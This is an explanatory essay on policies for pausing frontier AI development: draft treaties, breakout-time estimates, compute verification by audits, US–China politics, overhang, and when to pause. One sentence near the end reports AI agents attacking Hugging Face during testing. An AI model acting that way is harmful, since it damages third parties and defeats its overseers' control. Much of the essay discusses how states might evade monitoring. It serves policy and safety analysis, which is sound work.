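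| | MIRI's draft treaty | Plan A | Deterrence by sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The treaty takes effect, with no sign of danger needed | The US and China make a deal after several AI crises | A rival seems to be seeking dominance through AI |
| What stops | Large training runs, and research that leads towards superintelligence | All new training at first, later only models above a shared ceiling | The threatening project |
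| What continues | Existing models, small training runs, specialised AI, chip production | Service to customers, chip production, later training below the ceiling | All other AI development |
| Who checks | American and Chinese inspectors, a joint technical body, spies | Auditors from the rival country | Spies |
| After a breach | Sanctions, loss of chips, possibly force | The rival destroys chips added since the deal | Cyberattacks, possibly missiles |

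### MIRI's draft treaty

The draft treaty, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025, sets limits on training that its authors describe as best guesses:

- Anyone may carry out a training run below 10^22 FLOP without permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer has to show its code and data to a joint technical body and use only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing.
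- Runs above 10^24 FLOP are illegal.
- For models that already exist when the treaty starts, further training above 10^23 FLOP is illegal.

Under the agreement, GPT-3's training run would have needed approval. GPT-4's used 21 times the maximum legal amount of compute, and Grok 3's used 350 times. The maximum is low partly because better algorithms will make every legal run more productive. People could keep using existing models.

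Countries could evade these limits by training in secret, so the treaty also covers chips. Within 120 days, each country would have to place every linked group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s in a facility it has declared to the technical body. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. On optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, but owners of small clusters might have to move them to a larger site and use them remotely.

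The most controversial part is a ban on some research. Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they see no alternative while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Progress can also come in jumps, and they cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2.

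The draft would therefore stop research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. It would also stop work on better AI chips and on training methods that avoid monitored sites. Applied work in areas such as medicine could continue. Each country would keep track of its own researchers, and the other side could interview them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to monitor. But they concede that a new approach to AI might need only a few people and ordinary computers.

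Enforcement would be weakest against the United States and China, the two most important members. At first they would be the only members of the treaty's governing council, and both would have to agree to any action. A country could request an inspection of a suspicious site, and the host would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own territory.

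The two governments could act together against a third country by demanding more monitoring, taking its chips or calling for sanctions. If one of them accused the other, the accuser would have to rely on its own spies and then on "protective actions", which the draft justifies as self-defence. The treaty would then depend on much the same threat as deterrence by sabotage.

### Plan A

In Plan A, the AI Futures Project aims to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040 and use the time to make it safe. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* gives two reasons for not seeking a permanent freeze: it would probably collapse within years or decades, and a longer freeze gives a secret project more time to succeed.

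Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A*, by a blogger who wrote a small part of the scenario, describes how the deal would work after both countries had declared their chips and paused new training:

1. The two governments move nearly all AI chips into licensed data centres, where auditors from the other country can check how companies use them. Auditors in the chip factories make sure that new chips go to the same places.
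2. In the early 2030s, companies start training better models again, up to a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same time.
3. In the mid-2030s, they pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts. They then use this AI to work out how to make superintelligence safe.

Companies would also have to publish how they train their models, which would make cheating easier to notice and help safety researchers. Conversations with customers would stay private.

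Chip production would continue throughout, so if the deal collapsed after several years, the race would resume with perhaps 10 or 100 times as much compute. Plan A proposes letting each country destroy the other's new chips. Each could control an off-switch for the other's chips, or companies could build new data centres in third countries, where an attack would be less likely to start a war. In the scenario, the United States builds in Mongolia and China builds in Canada.

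Both governments would find this hard to accept, because after two years most of the world's chips would be new, and a rival could destroy them by mistake as well as in response to cheating. A president would agree only if they feared superintelligence more than dependence on China.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that a country would see a rival's attempt to build superintelligence as a threat to its survival, whether the rival kept control of the system or lost it. The country would therefore try to disable the project before it succeeded. They call this *mutual assured AI malfunction*, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the major powers' position.

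A country would begin by spying. It could then secretly damage a training run, attack the power supply or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre. Under the proposal, countries would make these steps clear in advance, so that neither side misreads an attack, and would build data centres far from cities.

Deterrence can work without a treaty or inspectors, but it is less clear what should trigger an attack. A treaty can ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, whereas governments may disagree about what counts as a bid for dominance. Spies could also have little to notice, because a software feedback loop could run on chips that a company already uses. A country could therefore attack too late to stop the bid, or so early that it starts a war over an ordinary training run.

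Covert sabotage may also gain little time, since a company can resume training from its last checkpoint. Destroying the chips would cause a longer delay, though copies of the weights could survive elsewhere. Sabotage is therefore most useful against a project that needs a large cluster for many months.

### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is how long a country that breaks an agreement needs to build the forbidden system. If the main obstacle is a single training run, it is roughly

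**training compute ÷ (number of chips × speed of each chip × utilisation),**

where utilisation is the share of the chips' maximum speed that the run achieves.

Suppose a country has hidden 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them at 40 per cent utilisation. Together they perform 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second, so a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 25 million seconds, or about 289 days. Doubling the number of chips halves the time, and so does using an algorithm that needs half as much compute.

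| Hidden chips | 10^26 FLOP | Half as much compute |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 145 days |
| 20,000 | 145 days | 72 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days |

The hypothetical 115-day response is fast enough for a breakout that takes 289 or 145 days, but 43 days too slow for one that takes 72. A treaty that was safe when governments signed it could therefore fail after one more hidden shipment and one better algorithm.

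The formula leaves out the time to gather chips and staff and to recover from failed experiments, all of which would lengthen a breakout. It also assumes the country trains a new model from scratch. If 10^25 FLOP of post-training could make an existing model dangerous, that training would take only 29 days on 10,000 chips.

The start of a treaty is a risky period too. During the 120 days that MIRI's draft allows for declaring chips, 10,000 of them could complete a training run of about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times the legal maximum. Scher and colleagues mention an alternative in which countries declare the largest data centres within 10 days and those with more than 10,000 chips in the next 30. This would shorten the undeclared period for the largest sites but give states longer to hide small ones.

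A country that left the treaty openly could also use its declared chips. If it managed to link a million of them, it could finish the 10^26 FLOP run in about three days. Scher and colleagues accept that dismantling all AI chips and the factories that make them might raise the breakout time to a decade or more. They prefer to keep the chips for useful work because they expect that good verification and a willingness to enforce the treaty will be enough. Their draft would allow the council to limit chip production, a milder measure than the production moratorium described earlier.

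Plan A is more optimistic about hidden chips. It claims that about 99 per cent of AI-relevant compute is in large data centres that countries could declare. According to Alexander, it estimates that investigators would find 98.5 per cent of existing chips, and that a project using the rest would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That calculation depends heavily on the size of the training run. The missing 1.5 per cent of Epoch AI's January count would be 225,000 H100-equivalents, which could complete 10^26 FLOP in 13 days. But training AI that can take over research may need much more compute. Tom Davidson assumed 10^29 FLOP in his spreadsheet models, which would take those chips about 35 years.

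Better algorithms would also shorten the time needed. If they improved threefold a year, the secret project could wait three years and then complete the equivalent run in about 16 months. Plan A's figure of more than a decade is therefore plausible only if the deal also greatly slows algorithmic progress, or if each country can hide far fewer chips than assumed here.

### Choosing the limit by breakout time

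The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep the country at least one year away from a bomb. A proposal from September 2026 applies the same method to AI. Governments would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from the best permitted model to a gravely dangerous one, and would limit which models are permitted so that this takes at least two to three years. Gravely dangerous models include those that can improve themselves without human help and those that enable attacks with biological weapons.

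The limit would have to be well below the danger level because each improvement in AI helps to produce the next, so going from 80 to 100 per cent of the way there could take less time than going from 60 to 80. The target is two to three years so that there would be at least one year even if the estimate is much too long.

Governments could lengthen the breakout time by lowering the permitted capability or reducing the number of chips one organisation may hold. For example, an organisation with GPT-6 might have the same breakout time as one with the older Claude Fable 5 and twice as many chips. If somebody leaked a more efficient training method, governments would tighten one of the limits to compensate.

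Breakout time is a better target than a fixed amount of training compute because it accounts for what a cheat could do with the remaining models and chips. But it is much harder to measure, since it depends on guesses about future research. Nuclear inspectors, by contrast, can weigh uranium and count centrifuges.

The proposal could also require deleting existing models. Its author, who thinks fully self-improving AI is only one to two years away at the present pace, would destroy at least the weights of GPT-6 and Anthropic's most capable models. Even if rivals could verify the deletion, anyone who broke the agreement could still start from the best open-weight models.

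### What inspectors can check now

The first task is to find the chips. Scher and colleagues think that data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide, and that intelligence services can probably find those with about 10,000. They are unsure whether clusters of 1,000 chips could be found, and expect those with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Governments could look for the smaller clusters using sales records, interviews with technicians, and reports from whistleblowers, to whom the draft treaty promises asylum.

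Satellite images are already useful for checking declarations. *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by the Federation of American Scientists, examined data centres in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and in Memphis, Tennessee. It found differences between what companies had announced and what the images showed.

Inspectors then have to find out what the chips are doing. They can confirm that a site has no power, but a site without power can't do useful work either. To let existing models run, they could replace the fast connections between chips with slow ones, which would hinder large-scale training in the same way as the fixed sets described earlier. The draft treaty's ban on research that undermines verification would help keep this method effective.

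Cankaya, in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working draft from MIRI, proposes a more precise check that would protect the secrets of companies and their customers:

1. Devices called *network taps* record the data that travels through the cables of a data centre.
2. For each record, the tap produces a *hash*, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the data. The inspecting country receives the hash, and the owner keeps the data.
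3. Later, the inspectors choose some of the hashes at random. The owner loads the matching data into an isolated computer system inside the monitored site.
4. The system reruns the work, checks that it matches the record, and reports only what the two countries have agreed to disclose, such as whether a job was training or inference.

Random checks can be effective even when inspectors look at very little. If they check a fraction *f* of all jobs and a secret project involves *n* jobs, their chance of picking at least one is

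**1 − (1 − f)^n.**

Checking one job in a thousand gives a 63 per cent chance of picking at least one from a project that runs 1,000 jobs, and more than 99 per cent for one that runs 5,000. This assumes that inspectors can recognise a forbidden job and that the owner can't run jobs outside the taps. Guards or cameras would have to watch the site, because Cankaya doesn't expect seals and chip security features alone to stop a government from tampering with the equipment.

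A mismatch could also result from an innocent fault. If inspectors excuse every mismatch as a malfunction, a country can cheat and blame its machines, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will destroy the agreement. Both sides would need to test the system together and agree in advance how to investigate mismatches.

| Check | What it can show | State of development |
|---|---|---|
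| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centres are | Usable now |
| Inspectors on site | How many chips there are and whether they have power | Usable now if countries admit them |
| Slow connections between chips | That large-scale training is impractical | Possible now, but weaker as algorithms improve |
| Network taps with random audits | Which jobs the chips ran | A design that could use existing parts |
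| Secure monitoring inside chips | What chips are doing without guards beside them | Two to five years of development |
| Review of what existing models are doing | Whether AI is helping with forbidden research | Unclear whether inspectors could do it reliably |

Cankaya's design goals are a system that countries can install within weeks or months, at less than 10 per cent of the cost of the hardware it monitors and ideally less than 1 per cent. Plan A estimates that its verification equipment would take one to two years to prepare and add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre. IFP wants government and industry to set up test sites and build a fully verifiable data centre, which would show whether such estimates are realistic.

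Most of the optimism about verification comes from a small group of researchers. Scher co-wrote the Oxford-led report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), by Harack, Trager and colleagues, and gave feedback on Cankaya's design. Onni Aarne also co-wrote the report, and MIRI's draft uses his estimate of two to five years for secure chips. These connections don't make the researchers wrong, but a test by engineers trying to cheat would be more convincing than another favourable assessment.

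The last row of the table is the most worrying. Scher and colleagues say that it is much easier to detect the creation of a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. They thought the monitoring problem was manageable because, in August 2025, existing models didn't seem able to contribute much to building superintelligence. That had changed by 2026, so a treaty that allowed unrestricted inference might leave the software feedback loop partly running.

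### Whether Washington and Beijing would agree

Plan A estimates a 5 to 20 per cent chance that it, or something like it, will happen. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, estimates a roughly 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe even if the plan is carried out. He defends it because he thinks every alternative is worse.

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that verification doesn't settle who gains from a deal. Plan A attracts China by sharing American research and giving Chinese companies time to catch up, but these are the terms Washington is most likely to reject. If a deal preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as a way to hold China back.

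The authors argue that both countries could prefer a tie. A tie would improve China's position because it is behind, and the United States would give up a lead that it can't safely use unless it can control its own AI. Kokotajlo now also thinks the United States should limit its own companies first and then invite China to do the same, partly because he expects an American slowdown to slow Chinese developers too. Going first would show good faith and make a deal easier to start, but it wouldn't resolve Friedman's question about who should be ahead when the deal ends.

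In the discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic who wanted a stricter halt argued that researchers could discover and publish an algorithm efficient enough to produce superintelligence on modest hardware, which would make controls on data centres useless. The critic wanted to restrict the sharing of AI research, with Chinese officials working in American laboratories and Americans in Chinese ones.

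Others replied that Plan A does try to slow algorithmic progress, and that most such progress depends on large amounts of compute. Secrecy is also seriously flawed, because if only the two governments knew about a very efficient algorithm, each could run it without the other noticing. Publishing it would be worse if it worked on ordinary computers, since anyone could then use it. Neither secrecy nor publication is safe after such a discovery, which is a reason to slow the research before anyone makes one.

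Talks between the United States and China are far from producing such an agreement. After Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, Axios reported that the countries had agreed to hold what Washington calls a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The United States also announced a channel for communicating about AI incidents, and the next exchange was due by November. MIRI suggests building up to its treaty in stages, starting with measures like these that increase trust and transparency. But neither the dialogue nor the channel involves limits on training, chip counts or inspections, so they don't yet lengthen anyone's breakout time.

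## When a pause is worth most and what happens when it ends

A pause could make AI more dangerous once it ends. If a government bans only large training runs, chipmakers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms. When the ban ends, developers can use this buildup, called an overhang, and AI may improve faster than it would have without the pause. People would then have less time to study each new level of capability or adapt to it. This risk is one of the main safety arguments against pausing.

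The size of the overhang depends on what continues during the pause. The table shows the factor by which a developer could increase the effective compute in its largest training run afterwards. It uses the growth rates from earlier sections, 2.6-fold a year for chips and threefold a year for algorithms.

| What continues | 6-month pause | 1-year pause | 2-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production only | 1.6 | 2.6 | 6.8 |
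| Algorithm research only | 1.7 | 3 | 9 |
| Both | 2.8 | 7.8 | 61 |

The two-year figures are probably too high, because a long pause would give companies less reason to buy chips or pay for research.

### Two ways progress could resume

Having more compute doesn't by itself determine how quickly developers could turn it into better models. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* describes two simple possibilities. In the *old-rate* case, developers resume where they stopped, at the same pace as before. In the *catch-up* case, they quickly reach the level they would have reached without the pause.

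Suppose an index of AI capability normally rises 15 points a year, close to the recent pace of the Epoch Capabilities Index. At the end of a six-month pause, the index would be 7.5 points lower than it would have been without the pause.

| Months since the pause began | No pause | Old rate | Catch-up within three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 6 | 107.5 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 111.25 | 103.75 | 111.25 |
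| 12 | 115 | 107.5 | 115 |
| 24 | 130 | 122.5 | 130 |

At the old rate, the index stays 7.5 points lower for good, so every later model arrives six months late. With catch-up, the pause leaves no lasting gap, and developers fit nine months of progress into three. In general, progress during the catch-up runs at

**1 + (length of pause ÷ length of catch-up)**

times its normal speed. That is three times normal speed in this example, and seven times if developers catch up within a month.

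AI Impacts expects the truth to be somewhere between the two models but doesn't know where. One test would be to imagine a training run in 2018 as large as GPT-4's. If the result would have been nearly as good as GPT-4, developers can catch up as soon as they have the chips. If it would have been much worse, they also need what they learn from intermediate AI models.

There are good reasons to doubt that a developer would fully catch up after a pause. A training run of 10^28 FLOP will probably go better if the same team did one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier. New models also bring in revenue, investors, staff and user data, and they help with research. A pause interrupts all of this, so a developer that restarts has less to work with than one that never stopped.

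But a pause that allows smaller runs lets researchers keep learning. When Anthropic postponed its next large run in November 2026, for example, its smaller-scale research continued. Stopping algorithm research as well would reduce the rebound, and so would stopping chip production, as the moratorium described earlier would.

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* quotes Nora Belrose's version of the overhang objection. If the computing power that a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.5 years, as it did from 2006 to 2021, a dollar will buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after 20 years. PauseAI proposes pausing the relevant improvements in hardware and algorithms too, though it admits that software is much harder to police. At Belrose's rate, the computing power that a dollar buys grows by only about 15 per cent in six months.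 Most of the overhang from a short pause comes from making more chips and finding better algorithms.

How a limit ends matters as much as what it covers. An overhang does no harm while everyone obeys the limit, and a government that raises the limit slowly can let developers use up the overhang in stages. The danger is that the limit could end suddenly, because the law expires, a court strikes it down, or a government abandons it in a panic about a foreign rival. AI Impacts therefore advises planning what comes after a limit before imposing it, for example a limit that rises gradually or safety tests for each large training run.

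### Evidence from other technologies

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have jumped ahead after a ban or a war. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* examines several hundred graphs of technological progress for cases where an outside event paused a steady trend and progress then rapidly returned to that trend. The only match was the land speed record, and it fit only partially.

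Nobody broke that record between 1939 and 1947, and there was little progress after that until 1963. Engineers had meanwhile developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could not easily get one until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record. Speeds then rose extremely fast for two years but didn't quite reach the old trend before another pause followed.

Other bans seem to have produced even less of an overhang. Americans drank less after Prohibition ended in 1933 than before it began, which doesn't suggest that alcohol suddenly became much cheaper. Biologists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, and strict guidelines replaced the ban a year later. People who want looser rules for nuclear power hope building costs will return to 1960s levels, but they don't expect costs to fall immediately to where the 1960s trend would have led by now.

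AI Impacts suggests that governments rarely lift a ban completely, and that investors and talented people leave a field that might face another ban. A ban can also slow progress in whatever the technology depends on. A ban on fast cars would barely affect jet engines, because fast cars account for almost none of the demand for them, but AI is a major market for GPUs and the only market for TPUs.

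In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, an online discussion of these findings, one participant proposed the Washington Naval Treaty as a counterexample. The treaty limited warships between the world wars, but aircraft kept improving, and the United States then built aircraft carriers very quickly. The researcher replied that the available data on navies weren't accurate even to within a factor of two. Another participant pointed out that the United States would have built a lot of ships in any war with Japan. Another objection to the findings was that AI researchers have often beaten the best previous results soon after getting better hardware.

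The historical evidence makes a full rebound after a long ban seem unlikely, but it applies much less to a pause of a few months. Investors won't abandon AI because of a short delay with a known end, and chipmakers will keep filling their orders. A short pause creates a smaller overhang than a long ban, but developers are more likely to use all of it.

Some people see the risk of an overhang as a reason to build AI as fast as possible. They argue that if the best models always need most of the world's computing hardware, no breakthrough can suddenly produce thousands of powerful copies. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares reject this in *Isn’t it important to race ahead because of “hardware overhang”?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think AI could improve suddenly even with no spare chips. A system that needed a large share of the world's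 hardware might discover algorithms and chip designs that soon let thousands of smarter and faster AIs run. They see a lot of room for such efficiency gains, because a data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a person about as much as a large light bulb. The surplus of chips at the end of a training run could have the same effect.

They add that producing smarter AIs sooner doesn't show anyone how to control them. They also point out that Sam Altman used the overhang argument in 2023 to justify moving fast, then rushed to build far more computing hardware, which increases the overhang. That is a fair criticism of Altman, but it doesn't refute the argument. Their other points show that racing wouldn't prevent a sudden jump, but leave open whether a pause would make the jump larger.

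### The case for pausing late

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks when people now alive should want someone to launch superintelligence. He compares the launch to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. Waiting for a better surgeon may help, but the patient could die first. His basic model has four inputs:

- Without superintelligence, people have an average of 40 years left, which he treats as a constant 2.5 per cent chance of dying each year.
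- If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, and they live for another 1,400 years on average.
- If it fails, everyone dies.
- Safety research reduces the chance of failure by a fixed percentage each year.

If the only choice were to launch now or never, launching would lengthen the average life whenever the chance of failure was below about 97 per cent, because (1 − 0.97) × 1,400 is roughly 40. This high threshold reflects how much a very long life counts in the model, but the calculation leaves out the option of waiting.

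When waiting is possible, it pays as long as safety research saves more expected life than ordinary deaths cost. The best time to launch comes when the chance of failure has fallen to

**(d − s)/(d + r),**

where d is the yearly death rate before superintelligence, s is the death rate after a successful launch, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces the risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, r is about 0.105 and the formula gives 18.6 per cent. Starting from a risk of 20 per cent, people should wait about eight months. Starting from 50 per cent, they should wait a little over nine years.

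Safety research probably won't progress at a constant rate. Before a system exists, researchers must study weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once they have it, they can test the system itself under restrictions and use it to help with their research. They make the easiest improvements early, and then progress slows.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives a scenario that favours a short, late pause. The system is ready, and the risk is 20 per cent. For the first 3.6 months, safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 70 per cent a year, to about 14 per cent. Over the next year the risk falls by a quarter, to about 10.5 per cent. After that it falls by only 5 per cent a year and people lose more by waiting than they gain, so the best pause is 1.3 years.

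If the system is five years away and safety improves by only 5 per cent a year until then, the best plan would be to build it immediately, if that were possible, and then pause for the same 1.3 years. Bostrom sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He would also let test results change the launch date. In one scenario, tests shorten the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 because good results allow an earlier launch. In another, they lengthen it from 3.9 years to about five. Tests help only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

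Bostrom doesn't take the model as an argument for any particular policy, and he warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good:

- If it comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help.
- Work may move to less careful developers or less cooperative countries, or into military projects that the rules exempt.
- Companies may spend their effort on paperwork that doesn't reduce the danger.
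- A temporary pause may become permanent, or enforcing it may require a dangerously powerful state.
- If hardware and algorithms keep improving, the end of the pause may bring an explosive advance.

The results depend heavily on the death rate. Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes only for himself, thinks Bostrom's 2.5 per cent is too high. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or 0.75 per cent. Using this rate in the formula lowers the acceptable risk from 18.6 to about 6 per cent and lengthens the wait from eight months to more than 11 years. That wait is somewhat too long, because the people alive today will die at a higher rate as they age. But Bostrom's figure exaggerates the deaths in the first years of a delay, which matter most when deciding on a short pause.

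Bostrom also leaves out future generations. Carlsmith gives them a lot of weight, so he counts the danger that another catastrophe, such as a pandemic or nuclear war, ends civilisation during the delay. He puts this risk at about 0.1 per cent a year. On his figures, another year's delay is worthwhile if it reduces the risk from AI by somewhere between 0.1 and one percentage point. He thinks safety research could easily achieve this each year for several years, though maybe not for decades.

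### Whether to stop before the danger is clear

The blogger felipecalerof also thinks that early pauses waste time. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, he calls the period just before AI becomes dangerous a *critical window*, because researchers can then study something close to the real problem and get the most help from AI. A pause that ends before the window opens adds no time to it, and may even shorten it by creating an overhang.

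The earlier index gives an example. Suppose the critical window runs from 105 to 110 points, which normally takes four months.

| Six-month pause | Time in the window at the old rate | Time in the window with catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 4 months |
| Before the window, at 100 | 4 months | About 6 weeks |
| Inside the window, at 107.5 | 10 months | Nearly 9 months |

Under either model, a pause inside the window more than doubles the time available. Pausing before the window leaves that time unchanged at best and cuts it by two-thirds at worst.

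The need for a nearly dangerous model to study is a strong argument against a short early pause that only postpones research. But governments can use an earlier pause to pass laws, train inspectors and negotiate treaties, none of which requires such a model. Chips with built-in off-switches also take years to develop and spread. If these preparations aren't ready when models become nearly dangerous, a pause may not be possible then.

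The main problem with waiting, as Barnett warned, is that people may recognise the threshold only after passing it. PauseAI thinks a pause is most likely to fail by coming too late. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell's advice to act as though an uncertain deadline will fall on the earliest plausible date. Treaties can take years to agree, so a campaign that begins when the danger is obvious may succeed only after the dangerous system exists.

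Bostrom's plan is especially vulnerable to this problem. It assumes that developers know when they have reached the threshold and can study the system safely before its full launch. But a system can do harm during testing, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they attacked Hugging Face. If the system also starts a software feedback loop, the developer may have to stop it within weeks and may not have 1.3 years to do research safely.

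Instead of a full pause, felipecalerof prefers limits on research compute that tighten or loosen as evidence comes in. In the example, halving the pace throughout the window would lengthen it from four months to eight, and people would see more capable models along the way. He accepts that a full pause may still be right if harm could appear suddenly, there are no reliable warning signs, or preparation takes a very long time. The case for stopping early rests on much the same conditions, so the disagreement is largely about whether tests can show that the window is open. Nobody has shown that they can do so reliably, which is a good reason to stop somewhat before the expected threshold.

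### Using the time and spending a lead

A pause reduces the danger only if people do useful work during it. Carlsmith considers alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, the most important work. Human researchers are few and slow, so he wants AI to do much of it. A pause would then have to let researchers use capable models and plenty of inference compute, though the same models could also help with forbidden research.

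Yudkowsky and Soares would instead use the pause to make humans more intelligent and have those people solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade, because researchers would have to develop the methods and then wait for the enhanced people to do the work. He doubts that a pause could last that long.

He also thinks it is a mistake to plan for one long pause followed by an unrestricted race. He would set a safety standard for each new level of capability and let developers move on when they meet it. PauseAI wants development to stay paused until there is broad agreement that it is safe. Carlsmith objects to very high standards of this kind, such as a formal proof of safety, because the world faces other dangers while it waits.

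Rival countries would find it harder to agree that a model is safe enough. American developers might have to show their methods to an international body whose staff could pass them to China. A secret Chinese project could then use those methods, so the pause could not safely last as long.

A developer that is ahead can pause without waiting for an agreement. Carlsmith calls this *burning a lead* if the developer restarts before its rivals overtake it, and *dropping out of the race* if it lets them pass. Bostrom finds burning a lead relatively attractive because it requires no new authority and is unlikely to become permanent. But the median lead on Epoch AI's index was about seven weeks, less than the 60 days that testing took in the hypothetical response. A developer should therefore finish as much of the testing as it can before it pauses.

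The two models of resumption also differ in how much of its lead a developer loses through this kind of pause. If progress resumes at the old rate, a leader that stops for seven weeks loses those weeks permanently and can't use them for a later pause. If it can catch up afterwards, it may regain much of its lead. A cautious leader can't count on catching up, so it should save most of its lead for the critical window.

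Even a large advantage in chips runs out as algorithms improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that a rival with a tenth of the compute would match a paused leader in a little over two years, though it could take anywhere from 17 months to almost four years.

The overhang also makes a long pause harder to enforce, because more companies and countries can afford to build the forbidden system and each has more to gain from doing so. Felipecalerof points out that governments would eventually have to either let capabilities rise or restrict chips and research directly.

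A longer pause also gives thieves more time to steal the model researchers are studying. If the risk of theft were 2 per cent a month, a figure used only for illustration, the chance of at least one theft would be 11 per cent after six months, 22 per cent after a year and 38 per cent after two years. A thief who ignores the pause could immediately run the model or train it further. Better security during the pause would lower the monthly risk, but others will try harder to steal a more capable model. A developer that can't protect a nearly dangerous model should stop before building it, even though researchers would learn more from having it.
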